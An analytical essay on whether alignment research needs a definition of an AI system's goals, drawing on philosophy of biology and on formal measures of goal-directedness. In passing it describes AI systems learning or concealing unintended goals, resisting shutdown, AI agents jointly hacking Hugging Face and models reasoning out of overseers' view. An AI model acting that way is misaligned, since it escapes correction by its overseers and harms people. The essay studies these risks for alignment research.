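# Does Biology's Progress Without Definitions Carry Over to the Goals of AI Systems?

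## What is the biological precedent, and what would defeat it?

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the outcomes that their developers and users intend. Researchers in the field worry that a system will learn the wrong goal during training or conceal a goal it has, and they build tests for both. But they have not agreed on what it takes for an AI system to have a goal. Roughly, a goal is an outcome that a system steers toward across varied circumstances, as a chess program steers toward checkmate against a wide range of opponents. This definition has proved hard to make exact because it is unclear how varied the circumstances must be, whether the system must represent the outcome internally, and what to say about a language model that pursues one thing in one conversation and another in the next.

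Some researchers hold that reliable progress on alignment has to wait for answers to questions such as what a goal is. Others point to biology, which advanced for centuries without agreed definitions of life, species or gene, and infer that alignment can advance without an agreed definition of a goal. This inference is the biological precedent. Critics reply with disanalogies, which are differences between the two fields offered as reasons why the precedent does not transfer. Alignment may need guarantees, while biologists could tolerate exceptions. Training or search can push AI systems into exactly the cases where a definition works worst. Some mistakes may be impossible to undo. Engineers also build AI systems, whereas biologists mostly study organisms that already exist.

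### The argument and the history behind it

The precedent is an argument from analogy, with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Biologists have never agreed on definitions of life, species or gene.
2. Biology has nevertheless made large and lasting progress, much of it on life, species and genes themselves.
3. Alignment research resembles biology in whatever respects allowed biologists to do without the definitions.
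4. Therefore alignment research can make progress without an agreed definition of a goal.

The conclusion is only that progress doesn't have to wait for a definition of goals. A definition might still be very useful.

The history supports the first two premises. Near the start of the second chapter of *On the Origin of Species*, Charles Darwin declined to discuss the existing definitions of species. None had satisfied all naturalists, he wrote, "yet every naturalist knows vaguely what he means when he speaks of a species". Darwin Online's *Variation under Nature*, which sets the versions of the chapter side by side, shows that he kept this remark through all six editions, from 1859 to 1872. In a letter to the botanist J. D. Hooker of 24 December 1856, Darwin listed the criteria that different naturalists favored, which were resemblance, descent, an original act of creation, and the sterility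 of crosses. Some considered sterility an unfailing test, while others thought it worthless. He blamed the confusion on "trying to define the undefinable". The *Origin* chapter also records that the term usually included an unknown element of separate creation, which his theory removed. Darwin thus explained how species arise while naturalists disagreed about what a species was and the common notion of one was partly false.

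Genetics also advanced before anyone knew what a gene was made of. In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant, a student in Thomas Hunt Morgan's fruit-fly laboratory, drew the first map of genes along a chromosome. Chromosomes exchange pieces when egg cells form, and Sturtevant reasoned that an exchange would separate two genes more often the farther apart they lay, so he could use the share of offspring with a new combination of traits to measure the distance between genes. Morgan said in his 1934 Nobel lecture that geneticists still did not agree on whether genes were real or purely fictitious, and that the answer made no difference to breeding experiments.

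Molecular biologists described much of the cell's machinery without first settling what life is. According to the philosopher of science Edouard Machery in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life* (2012), this success came first, and the discovery that all living things share a molecular basis then led some biologists to propose definitions. Francis Crick, for instance, suggested in 1981 that self-reproduction, evolution and metabolism are together necessary and sufficient for life.

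No such proposal has been generally accepted. For *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025) asked researchers who had published relevant work to define life, or to argue that no one can, in about three sentences. They hand-picked the researchers from biology, physics, computer science, engineering and neighboring fields, and analyzed 68 answers from 14 countries, including 41 from the United States and two of their own. When they sorted the definitions manually, the most common theme was dynamics and self-organization (29%), followed by thermodynamics (26%) and information (25%). Respondents also split on more basic matters, with 57% describing life in terms independent of any observer and 54% treating it as a matter of degree. Seven objected to strong definitions altogether.

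Bender and colleagues then had three language models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) rate every pair of definitions on a scale from −1, for incompatible, to 1, for aligned. They averaged eighteen ratings per pair and used a clustering algorithm to sort the definitions into eight groups. Two of these clusters held 66% of the definitions. The larger, with 24, treats life as a self-maintaining, goal-directed system that processes information, and the other, with 21, is about self-organizing systems that dissipate energy. Bender and colleagues take this concentration as a hint of emerging consensus, which seems generous. The models' separate ratings yielded from 7 to 11 clusters, and all three models agreed on whether two definitions belonged together for only 53.7% of pairs. Bender and colleagues also don't claim that the sample represents any field. Still, 68 conflicting definitions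 are enough to show that specialists disagree about what life is. The largest cluster also explains life in terms of goals, which makes it a little awkward to look to biology for clarity about goals.

### Is the missing definition a loss?

Persistent disagreement about the definition of life could still be harmful, since biologists might have progressed faster with a good definition. Machery thinks they would not have, and he makes a stronger claim than the precedent requires, that defining life is either impossible or pointless. He takes a definition to be a set of properties that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for being alive. He argues that anyone seeking one must be trying to define either the everyday concept of life, which produces ordinary people's intuitions about what is alive, or a theoretical concept that belongs to some science.

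He argues that the everyday concept has no definition to find. Psychologists have largely abandoned the idea that people carry definitions in their heads. If "murder" meant "kill intentionally" plus further conditions, people should take longer to process it than "kill", but experiments by Jerry Fodor and colleagues found no difference in speed. People also classify typical members of a category faster and more reliably than odd ones, which a list of necessary conditions does not explain. Throwing out the verdicts that don't fit a definition would not solve the problem, because there are many ways to choose what to throw out, and each would produce a different definition.

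The scientific concept of life has too many competing definitions. Researchers who study the origin of life want a permissive definition because they deal with entities simpler than any present cell. Researchers in artificial life, who write self-copying programs and sometimes claim that the programs are alive, have reason to want a demanding one, since meeting a weak standard would impress nobody. A definition in terms of evolution suits a laboratory where researchers can watch molecules evolve, but it is of little use for a probe that won't be on another planet long enough to observe evolution. Machery expects each discipline to end up with its own definition, and sees no way to say which of them captures life itself. Requiring that a living thing satisfy all of these definitions, or at least one, would only create another competing definition.

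How much of this carries over to goals depends on whether alignment is more like one discipline or several. Machery argues against a scientific definition of life because several disciplines with separate agendas study it. He is more hopeful about a definition within a single discipline, because its members agree on what they want to explain and with what tools, and he has some sympathy for the proposal that each field use the definition it converges on. Alignment could fit either case. Someone who tests language models for deception, someone who proves theorems about idealized agents and someone who drafts regulation may well want different notions of a goal. If so, Machery's reasoning favors several local definitions of a goal rather than none.

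The opposing view is that some fields need to distinguish living from nonliving things. Machery reports the reasons their members give: they deal with things whose status is unclear, such as synthetic chemical systems simpler than bacteria; they have to separate the essential features of life from the merely typical ones; and they want a definition to guide their work, for example in designing instruments to look for life elsewhere. The introduction to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* grants that most people get by with ignoring marginal cases or accepting fuzzy boundaries, but names astrobiology, origin-of-life research and synthetic biology as areas where a definition may help. The entry also says that using one word in several senses costs researchers time and money.

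Bich and Green (2016), in *Is defining life pointless?*, answer Machery more directly. They accept that there is no consensus on necessary and sufficient conditions for life, but deny that this makes definitions useless. A working definition can shape a research agenda and provide a standard for judging results. An example from Machery's own survey supports them. A group building self-copying molecules defined life as a self-sustained chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution, and concluded that the copying should be exponential because selection appeared to require it. The definition gave the chemists a goal without having to settle what life is.

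### Three kinds of definition

Much of this disagreement comes from people using "definition" to mean different things. A dictionary definition records how people use a word, so it gives little guidance about cases where usage is not yet established. An operational definition narrows down the phenomena well enough for some practical purpose and can survive counterexamples. A theoretical definition states the conditions that all and only the members of a category meet, so a single counterexample, even an imaginary one, refutes it.

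The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the evolutionary definition just mentioned, which NASA uses, operational. The definition excludes mules, which are sterile, and may include viruses. Strictly speaking, an operational criterion is a rule for classifying cases by a test that someone can actually perform, without defining what the thing essentially is. The label can mislead here because a lander on Mars could hardly carry out the test for evolution.

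The same distinction applies to goals. A dictionary would report that people use "goal" to mean what someone is trying to achieve. An operational criterion might count a system as having a goal if it still reaches the same outcome after an experimenter blocks its usual route. A theoretical definition would state what it takes for any possible system to have a goal, including systems nobody has built. The alignment researcher John Wentworth is asking for something close to a theoretical definition when he asks for the "True Name" of a concept, a mathematical formulation that keeps working under strong optimization pressure. The biological precedent is an argument against needing a theoretical definition, but it doesn't support working without operational criteria, because biologists used them all the time.

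### How biologists managed

The first of four ways biologists managed without definitions was to use operational criteria, each made for a particular job. None of these criteria works everywhere, and biologists didn't need one that did. Sturtevant counted offspring. The Viking landers of 1976 looked for signs of microbial metabolism on Mars. Zoologists often ask whether two populations interbreed, but bacteria don't mate, so bacteriologists compare genomes instead.

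Biologists could also rely on clear examples that everyone accepted. Machery observes that any scientific definition of life is bound to count dogs, insects and plants as living and rocks and cars as not. Because they share these examples, people with rival definitions can be confident that they are studying the same subject. They can also use the examples to catch a bad criterion. Critics of metabolic definitions can point to fire, and critics of thermodynamic definitions can point to crystals, because everyone already agrees that neither is alive.

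Tolerating exceptions also helped biologists work without a definition of life. A virologist can sequence a virus, trace its spread and develop a vaccine without deciding whether the virus is alive, and the vaccine works equally well either way. Mules fail the evolutionary definition of life, but people still treat them as animals. Exceptions like these cause few problems because how we classify them has little practical importance.

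Finally, biologists corrected their concepts over time. Botanists dropped the everyday category of lilies, which matches no group in scientific classification. Naturalists stopped including separate creation in their idea of a species. The philosopher Carol Cleland draws a parallel with chemistry. Alchemists classed certain strong acids with water, under names such as *aqua fortis*, until chemists learned from atomic theory that water is H2O and the acids are different substances. They needed the theory to improve the concept, and could not have done so sooner by reflecting on the word "water".

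The four means support one another. A crude criterion does limited harm where clear examples expose its faults, and people can tolerate an exception more easily if they expect to return to it.

### The same appeal in writing on AI

The AI researcher Richard Ngo relied on the last of these means in a 2022 introduction to the alignment problem for readers who know machine learning. He described artificial general intelligence as an agent that performs at or above human level on a wide range of cognitive tasks. He conceded that this was imprecise, but argued that important scientific concepts commonly start out vague and become clearer, and gave the examples of energy in seventeenth-century physics, fitness in early nineteenth-century biology and computation in early twentieth-century mathematics. He later defined a trained system's goals as the outcomes that it robustly represents as having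 high value. He admitted that this was not very precise either, but hoped that a vague definition could guide experiments.

Unlike life, species and gene, Ngo's examples of energy, fitness and computation did not stay vague. Population geneticists gave fitness a mathematical form in the early twentieth century, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing gave exact definitions of computation in 1936. Some results required this precision. For example, proving that no mechanical procedure can solve a given problem requires first defining what counts as a mechanical procedure. So Ngo's remark is good support for starting with a vague notion of a goal, but weaker support for keeping one indefinitely. Ngo himself named the lack of formal frameworks for describing alignment problems as a major reason to expect those problems to be hard.

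### A test for disanalogies

Disanalogies challenge the third premise, that alignment resembles biology in the respects that mattered to biology's progress. Naming a difference is not enough to undermine this premise, since any two fields differ in many ways. AI systems run on silicon, for example, but that has no bearing on whether alignment needs definitions. A disanalogy must pass three tests before it counts against the precedent.

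1. Is the difference real?
2. Does it disable one of the four means by which biologists managed: local operational criteria, agreed clear examples, tolerance of exceptions, or correction over time?
3. If it does, does it create a need for a definition of goals, or for something else, such as better measurement or more caution?

To test whether the difference is real, we should look at all of biology, including its applied branches. Synthetic biologists build organisms, though critics tend to compare alignment with the work of a naturalist sorting beetles. If some branch of biology has the feature that biology supposedly lacks, and its practitioners did well without a definition, the objection loses most of its force. If they did badly or had to write a definition, the objection becomes somewhat stronger.

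The question about the four means ties the objection to a mechanism. A critic who says that the stakes are higher in AI has only expressed a worry. If the critic adds that one unhandled exception could be disastrous at such stakes, the objection is specifically to the tolerance of exceptions.

Even where alignment differs from biology, the difference may call for something other than a definition. For example, a critic might say that alignment lacks biology's stock of agreed clear examples. This is partly true. Most people would agree that a chess program has the goal of checkmate and that a rock has no goal, but they disagree about large language models, which are the systems that matter most. This disagreement also weakens one of the four means. But a definition would do little to fix this, because without clear examples nobody could check whether the definition was right. A more direct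 response would be to create clear examples by training systems toward a known outcome and then seeing whether the available tests can detect it. This kind of measurement would be difficult, since the outcome that training rewards may not be the one the trained system comes to pursue.

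## What would a definition of goals be used for?

Alignment researchers would use a definition of goals to predict how future systems will behave, detect what a trained system is aiming at, specify what to train a system for, and certify that a system is safe. Biologists use "species" and "gene" for only some of these purposes, so biology's progress without definitions may not carry over to all of them.

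Researchers use the concept of a goal to predict how AI systems that nobody has built yet would behave. For example, some argue that a capable system would resist shutdown almost whatever its goal was, because it could not reach the goal while switched off. Biologists also use their concepts to make predictions. A geneticist who knows how far apart two genes lie can estimate the results of a cross that no one has made, and Darwin used the idea of a species to reason about how new species arise.

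Detection means finding out which goals a trained system has, if any. Biologists do comparable work when they identify a specimen or locate a gene, but they usually have a list of known species or a reference genome to compare with. No one has a catalog of the goals that training can produce.

Specification means putting what a developer wants into a form that training can use. This mostly requires defining one particular goal, such as serving a patient's interests. A general definition of "goal" also matters if the developer wants a system that helps people pursue their own goals, or one that has no goals beyond its assignment. Biologists rarely need definitions of "species" or "gene" to specify what they want. A wheat breeder, for example, can select plants for yield without defining either term.

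Certification means showing that a system is safe enough to use, perhaps by showing that it has no goal that would lead it to harm people. The nearest biological case is the US Endangered Species Act, which protects species and so requires officials to decide what counts as one. The act settles some disputes by defining "species" to include subspecies and distinct populations of vertebrates. An official who draws the line badly may leave some animals without protection, but nobody relies on the word "species" to show that an animal is harmless.

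### Wentworth's argument for exact definitions

John Wentworth argues in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) that alignment strategies typically need exact definitions of a few basic concepts, including goals. His argument is mainly relevant to specification and detection.

He starts from a plan that he calls stupid but finds instructive. Under it, people label plans and outcomes as good or bad, and developers train an AI system to pursue the good ones. One problem is that people sometimes label bad things as good, so training rewards whatever looks good to them. Another is that the system may learn to pursue something that only matches the labels during training. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproductive success, but humans now use condoms to have sex without reproducing.

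Neither problem has to be serious in ordinary conditions, because things that look good usually are good. Wentworth thinks both become serious under strong optimization pressure, when a system searches hard for whatever scores best. In a story he uses to illustrate this, Soviet planners rewarded a nail factory for the number of nails it made, and it produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, it produced nails like lumps of steel. Count and weight were both reasonable signs of a productive factory until its managers had a reason to raise them by any means. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a proxy stops tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes it.

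Wentworth argues that not every measure eventually fails like this, and gives an example from electronic security. Engineers worry that a device leaks its internal signals by radio, so they design it to have zero correlation between the radio signal and the internal ones. An adversary still extracts the secrets by using more complicated statistics. If the engineers had made the mutual information zero instead, no analysis of the radio signal could have helped the adversary.

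A leaked signal can have zero correlation with an internal signal and still reveal information about it. Suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leaked signal Y is X², as if an eavesdropper could measure the signal's strength but not its sign. Two quantities have zero correlation when the average of their product equals the product of their averages. Here XY is X³, which averages zero, and X also averages zero, so the correlation is zero. But the eavesdropper can infer that X is 0 when Y is 0, and that X is −1 or 1 when Y is 1. Seeing Y raises the chance of guessing X correctly from one third to two thirds.

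Mutual information measures how much Y reduces the uncertainty about X, whatever form their relationship takes. X has three equally likely values, so its uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Once the eavesdropper has seen Y, no uncertainty remains in a third of cases, and one bit remains in the other two thirds, where X could still be either of two equally likely values. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.67 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.92 bits. The correlation is zero because it measures only straight-line relationships. If the mutual information were zero, X and Y would be statistically independent, and no calculation from Y would improve a guess about X.

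Mutual information is Wentworth's example of a True Name, and he wants the same for the concepts used in alignment. Developers would need a True Name of human values, or of some substitute such as "do what I mean", because people mislabel outcomes. A system may also learn the wrong goal, so developers would need True Names of "goal" and "optimizer" to inspect a trained system for a part that pursues something they never intended. Attempts to define these terms lead to others, such as what it means for a system to have a model of the world, which is why the research can look like philosophy. Wentworth counts a definition as successful only if researchers show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever satisfies it also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

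The example shows that an exact definition can withstand pressure that defeats a rough one. The argument also depends on "goal" having an exact definition and on alignment failing without it, and the example shows neither. Even the nail problem was solved without a definition of a good nail. Wentworth says competition and the reputations of nail makers solved it long before anyone had a robust mathematical theory of either. He answers that people also repeatedly got markets badly wrong, and that developers who succeed by accident can't tell which parts of their method matter. This answer is most convincing where failures look fine at first. A carpenter soon finds out that a nail is bad, but the users of an AI system that only appears helpful may not find out until much later.

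### The commenters' objections

One commenter on Wentworth's post objected that nobody can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. Two fair coins flipped three times each may both come up heads, heads, tails. Anyone who estimated the mutual information from those flips would get 0.92 bits, the same as for X and Y above, even though the coins are independent. More flips would shrink the error but not remove it, and in a physical device some slight dependence probably always remains. Wentworth replied that an approximation is good enough if it stays close in every situation. Even so, researchers could have a perfect definition of a goal and still have no way to tell whether a particular system has one.

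Another commenter pointed out that a radio signal and a device's electricity use could together reveal a secret key even if no two of the three shared any information. Suppose the key is a single bit, the electricity use reveals a random bit, and the radio signal is 1 when those two bits differ and 0 when they match. An adversary can learn nothing about the key from either measurement alone, but can work it out from both. The engineers in this case chose the right definition but applied it to too few variables. A third commenter defended exact definitions as a way of organizing the search for such mistakes. If engineers prove that a device leaks nothing under stated assumptions, and it leaks anyway, they know that one of the assumptions is false.

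Another exchange was about whether such definitions exist at all. A commenter asked what the True Name of a crab would be, or of a ghost. The crab body shape has evolved several times in separate lineages, and everyday English extends the word to horseshoe crabs, which are more closely related to spiders. Zoologists study all these animals without an exact definition of "crab". The person who replied agreed that "crab" probably has no True Name, but suggested that something more general might, such as how crab-like things use abstractions to achieve their goals. They added that heat and motion also looked like a muddle before anyone had a theory of them.

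The dispute is partly over whether "goal" is more like "crab" or more like "heat". The suggested replacement doesn't settle this, because it contains the word "goals". Wentworth is optimistic because of his own experience. He wrote in the same discussion that he had once thought biology was inherently messy, but research in systems biology changed his mind. On this view, biologists were missing concepts they could have found, and their progress without definitions shows only that they got by in the meantime. Another commenter answered that even a full set of explanations for what cells do would be far more complicated than the simple abstractions of physics.

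### Two formal measures

Researchers have already proposed exact definitions of goal-directedness. Two of these definitions build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may treat something as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. Describing it as a device means giving a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs. Describing it as an agent means naming something it maximizes and predicting that it will mostly choose the best actions for doing so. The agent description works poorly for a falling stone, because a desire to reach the ground would not explain why its path is curved. It works well for a network that plays Go well, because "it wants to win" is short, while a mechanical description would be mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking weights. For a thermostat,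 the two descriptions are about equally simple.

Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a number. They start with even odds that a system is an agent or a device, calculate how probable its behavior is under each kind of description, and update the odds by Bayes' rule. The probability that the system is an agent is the likelihood of its behavior under the agent descriptions, divided by the sum of the two likelihoods.

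They tried the method on a triangle that moved around a small grid containing walls and four colored balloons, which were the only goals they considered. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the method favored the device description by more than a hundred million to one. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the method favored the agent description by more than 900 to one. It also favored the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36.

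On another path, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. It was classified as an agent if Orseau and colleagues assumed that agents could change goals along the way, and as a device if they did not.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. For a given goal, it considers every level of success a system could have. For each level, it predicts that the system will behave as randomly as it can while still achieving that level, so the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of skill. The score is how much better the best of these predictions fits the system's actual behavior than pure chance does.

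Suppose a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side, and it goes toward the cheese 90% of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 0.9. A prediction is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, which averages 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.33. Giving each side a probability of 0.5 scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference between these two averages, about 0.37 nats (the unit of information used with natural logarithms). A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. One that went there 80% of the time would score 0.19, and one that moved at random would score zero.

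A mouse that avoided the cheese 90% of the time would also score 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the measure reflects how unlikely the mouse's results are to be accidental, and steady avoidance is no more likely to be accidental than steady pursuit. They also prove that a system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect. When they don't know what the goal might be, they search through a range of possible goals and take the highest score.

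MacDermott and colleagues name two weaknesses of the measure that matter for detection. First, the score depends heavily on which variables the researcher picks. Any system that always responds in the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so scoring a language model against the text it writes would be uninformative. But the score may be misleadingly low if nobody thinks to measure the outcome the system is really pursuing. Second, the score depends on the situations the system happens to encounter. Two almost identical systems can get very different scores if one early difference takes them to different parts of their environment.

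### Does goal-directedness depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively". Part of their support for this is weak. They describe a mouse in a grid without cheese, where random wandering is as good as any other strategy, and object that every system then counts as directed toward things it can't influence. But they acknowledge that the goal-directedness score in such a case is zero, and object only that zero is also the highest possible score.

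Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment doesn't establish much either. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and the researchers infer from this that networks do not encode goals directly. But sorting points into two groups is hardly steering toward an outcome, and other methods might succeed where these classifiers failed.

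Their argument about granularity is much better. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and the same run fits all three. An observer can rule some of these out by changing the situation, such as by swapping in a different cheese, but there is always a further condition to test. MacDermott and colleagues met a version of this problem in their experiments. They placed a simulated agent in a grid and enlarged the area that counted as its goal. The score for reaching that area fell, because more ways of moving would reach it by accident. When they let the method search for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so its behavior also fitted the narrower goal of reaching only those.

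A measurement can depend on the observer's choices without being arbitrary. Whether two populations belong to one species may depend on the criterion a biologist uses, but anyone who knows the criterion can check the answer. Similarly, a goal-directedness score is a definite number once someone has chosen the variables, the environment and the candidate goals. Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative because the result depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

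This dependence is a bigger problem when someone wants to show that a system isn't goal-directed, because a low score means only that the system doesn't appear to pursue any of the goals the observer thought of. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not mean that a system lacks it.

Rajcic and Søgaard recommend putting AI systems into realistic simulations and observing how they behave over time, without first attributing goals to them. This roughly follows the precedent from biology, since it replaces a disputed definition with criteria that researchers can apply.

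### Testing for a known goal

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, show that researchers can evaluate goal-directedness without a general definition of goals. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, a text map of a grid and told it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The model made ten attempts on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. Because the map showed the whole grid, the researchers could work out the best moves and count how often the model chose one.

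The model chose a best move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout. An object that looked like a goal distracted it more easily. In a version with a key but no door to open, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it toward the key.

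Arghal and colleagues then trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The probe labeled around 70% of squares correctly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

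Some of that agreement may be due to chance, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is right. Arghal and colleagues also altered the model's internal activity, but its choices changed only when the alteration covered all layers at once, so it is unclear whether the model uses anything like the reconstructed map to decide where to go.

The study supports applying biology's precedent to one kind of detection. Arghal and colleagues had a clear example and an operational criterion, and they learned something about the model without defining goals in general. But they knew the goal in advance because they had written it into the prompt, an advantage that people who worry about hidden goals don't have.

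*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) explains why an unknown goal is so much harder to find. Behavior results from both goals and beliefs, and without further assumptions the same behavior fits many combinations of the two. A drone that sets a pizza down on a highway might be trying to cause a crash, or its map might mark the highway as the delivery address. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that avoids this problem by assuming the goal is known. If an agent does nearly as well as possible under a wide range of changes to its surroundings, we can infer from its choices what it believes causes what in the parts of the environment that matter to its goal.

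Levine calls for precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" that researchers can use to measure AI systems, and he sets out two candidates. In economics and game theory, an agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible course of events, and acts to maximize the expected value of that number. In a tradition from theoretical neuroscience, a goal is a probability distribution over observations, and the agent acts to avoid observations that would be surprising under that distribution. For example, if a person's distribution puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C, a lower temperature would be surprising, so the person puts on a coat to avoid it.

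The economic and neuroscientific definitions overlap more than they seem to. If the utility of an observation is the logarithm of its probability, minimizing expected surprise is the same as maximizing expected utility. But under the neuroscientific definition, an agent also values gaining information for its own sake, while an agent under the economic definition seeks information only when it helps with something else. A researcher could therefore reach different conclusions about whether curiosity is one of a system's goals, depending on which definition they used.

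### Biologists disagree about agents too

Biology has no settled definition of an agent for AI researchers to borrow. In a 2023 paper on the concept of an agent in biology, the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha distinguishes four meanings of the word. In the least demanding sense, an agent is anything that does something, rather than having something happen to it, so a beating heart qualifies. A second meaning, borrowed from AI, requires an entity to sense its surroundings and change its behavior in response, which covers virtually all organisms and also thermostats. A third comes from economics, where an agent is rational if its choices maximize its utility. Philosophers often use a fourth, which restricts the word to beings that act because of beliefs, desires and intentions, and they disagree about whether any animals besides humans qualify.

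Okasha also separates two reasons for describing organisms as agents. Some biologists hold that organisms really are agents, and that this sets them apart from organs and species. Others only find it useful to reason as if organisms were agents, for example when explaining how natural selection shaped their behavior. He doubts that any of the four meanings captures what is distinctive about organisms, which he suspects is their autonomy.

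*Mind Everywhere*, a 2026 article, counts any system that can promote its goals as an agent, which may include cells, organisms, people and social groups. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, describe the extension of agency to cells and tissues as recent and try to clarify when talk of goals applies. They note that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and take less computation than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works.

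Biologists study goal-directed behavior itself without an agreed definition of it, which supports the precedent in one respect. But without an agreed definition, people can easily slide from one meaning to another. *“Dirty concepts” in AI alignment discourses*, a summary of a talk by Javier Gomez-Lavin with comments on alignment, describes this happening in both cognitive science and alignment. Cognitive scientists often discuss working memory in broad terms at the start of a paper and then measure something much narrower. Gomez-Lavin proposes that they keep a record of the different working definitions instead of insisting on one. The summary recommends the same for "agency" and for other terms, including "goals".

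### How much vagueness each job tolerates

A fairly vague idea of goals is enough for rough predictions. The argument about shutdown requires only that a system steers toward something and can't do so when switched off. Some forecasts don't involve goals at all. Levine points to the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It has doubled about every seven months since 2019 on a set of software tasks, and faster recently. A trend like this may help someone estimate what future systems will be able to do, but not what they will try to do.

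A vague concept of goals is often enough to detect one when the evidence is plain. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took part in hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Levine notes that the goal came from another AI agent and not from any human. The investigators didn't need a theory of goals to recognize it, because they relied on transcripts in which the agents reasoned in readable text about how to carry out the attack. This approach would be less useful with newer models, which Levine says are increasingly able to reason without producing such text.

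Specifying a goal for training leaves less room for an imprecise definition, because training optimizes the system for whatever the developer wrote down. Developers can improve the definition, or they can rely on people's judgments of the system's behavior instead. The nail makers' customers never wrote down what a good nail was, but they gave the makers a reason to make good ones by refusing to buy bad ones. Relying on judgment works only if the people judging can tell good results from results that only look good.

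How vague a definition of goals can be in certification depends on what the developer claims. To claim that a system passed a set of tests, the developer needs only an operational criterion for passing them. But the claim that the system has no harmful goals covers every goal it could have, including ones nobody has thought to look for.

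## Does alignment need guarantees that biology never needed?

A developer who wants to certify an AI system can offer an average-case assurance or a worst-case guarantee. An average-case assurance is evidence that failures are rare on cases like those tested. Let L(x) be the loss in case x, a number for how badly the system behaves there, and let D be the distribution that the cases come from. The developer then claims that

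E[L(x)] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D.

In words, the loss averages no more than some small number ε. A worst-case guarantee is an argument that no case in a stated class C leads to an unacceptable failure:

L(x) ≤ B, for every x in C,

where B is the largest loss that anyone is willing to accept.

The difference between these claims matters when a rare failure does great harm. Suppose a system causes a loss of a million units in one case out of ten million and no loss otherwise. Its average loss is 0.1, which may look excellent. That average limits how common the disaster can be, since the average would exceed 0.1 if the disaster happened more often. But it doesn't rule the disaster out, and it covers only cases drawn from D.

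Alignment may need worst-case guarantees, whereas biologists could manage with average-case assurance. If so, alignment researchers can't tolerate exceptions, which was one of the ways biologists made progress without definitions.

### Why biologists can live with exceptions

The best-known definition of a species counts populations as one species if their members can interbreed in nature. It doesn't work for organisms that reproduce without sex. Some species of whiptail lizard, for example, are entirely female, and their eggs develop without fertilization. Read strictly, the definition either makes every female her own species or doesn't apply to them at all. Zoologists classify these lizards by their anatomy and genes, and still use interbreeding to classify birds and mammals.

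They can do this because the failure doesn't affect other cases. An ornithologist's explanation of why two kinds of warbler stay distinct is no worse because the concept fails for the lizards. The failure also does little harm, since misclassifying a lizard usually leads only to a correction in a later paper. Taxonomists' concepts therefore kept both the average loss and the maximum loss small without anyone having to prove that they would, so taxonomists rarely had to choose between the two.

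### Christiano's argument against relying on averages

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that good average performance on the training distribution is not enough for a powerful AI system, because the system might quickly do irreversible damage. In his view, it must not have even a small chance of failing too badly, including in situations unlike its training.

How far this applies depends on what the system can do. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and average performance is the right target, from high-stakes ones, where developers have to avoid the worst failures. A single mistake by a program that controls a power grid could be catastrophic, which is rarely true of a mistake by a taxonomist or by a program that suggests titles for photographs.

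Even in high-stakes settings, Christiano wants a worst-case guarantee only against malign failures, in which a system remains competent but serves an unintended goal. He considers it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate every benign failure, in which a system performs poorly on something new.

Christiano's target for training doesn't mention goals, although the guarantee seems to depend on a definition of them, because a failure is malign only if the system is pursuing something. He wants a model that never produces an output that an overseer much smarter than the model would judge catastrophically bad. The overseer's judgment serves as an operational criterion, so it has to be good, and Christiano says an overseer may struggle to recognize a malign failure without knowing what information the model has.

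Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* builds on Christiano's idea of acceptable behavior. Acceptability can be any concept that meets two conditions. First, developers can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. Second, requiring the model to always behave acceptably doesn't make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing interesting. An acceptability guarantee therefore combines an average-case standard for how well the model performs with a worst-case standard for whether it ever behaves unacceptably.

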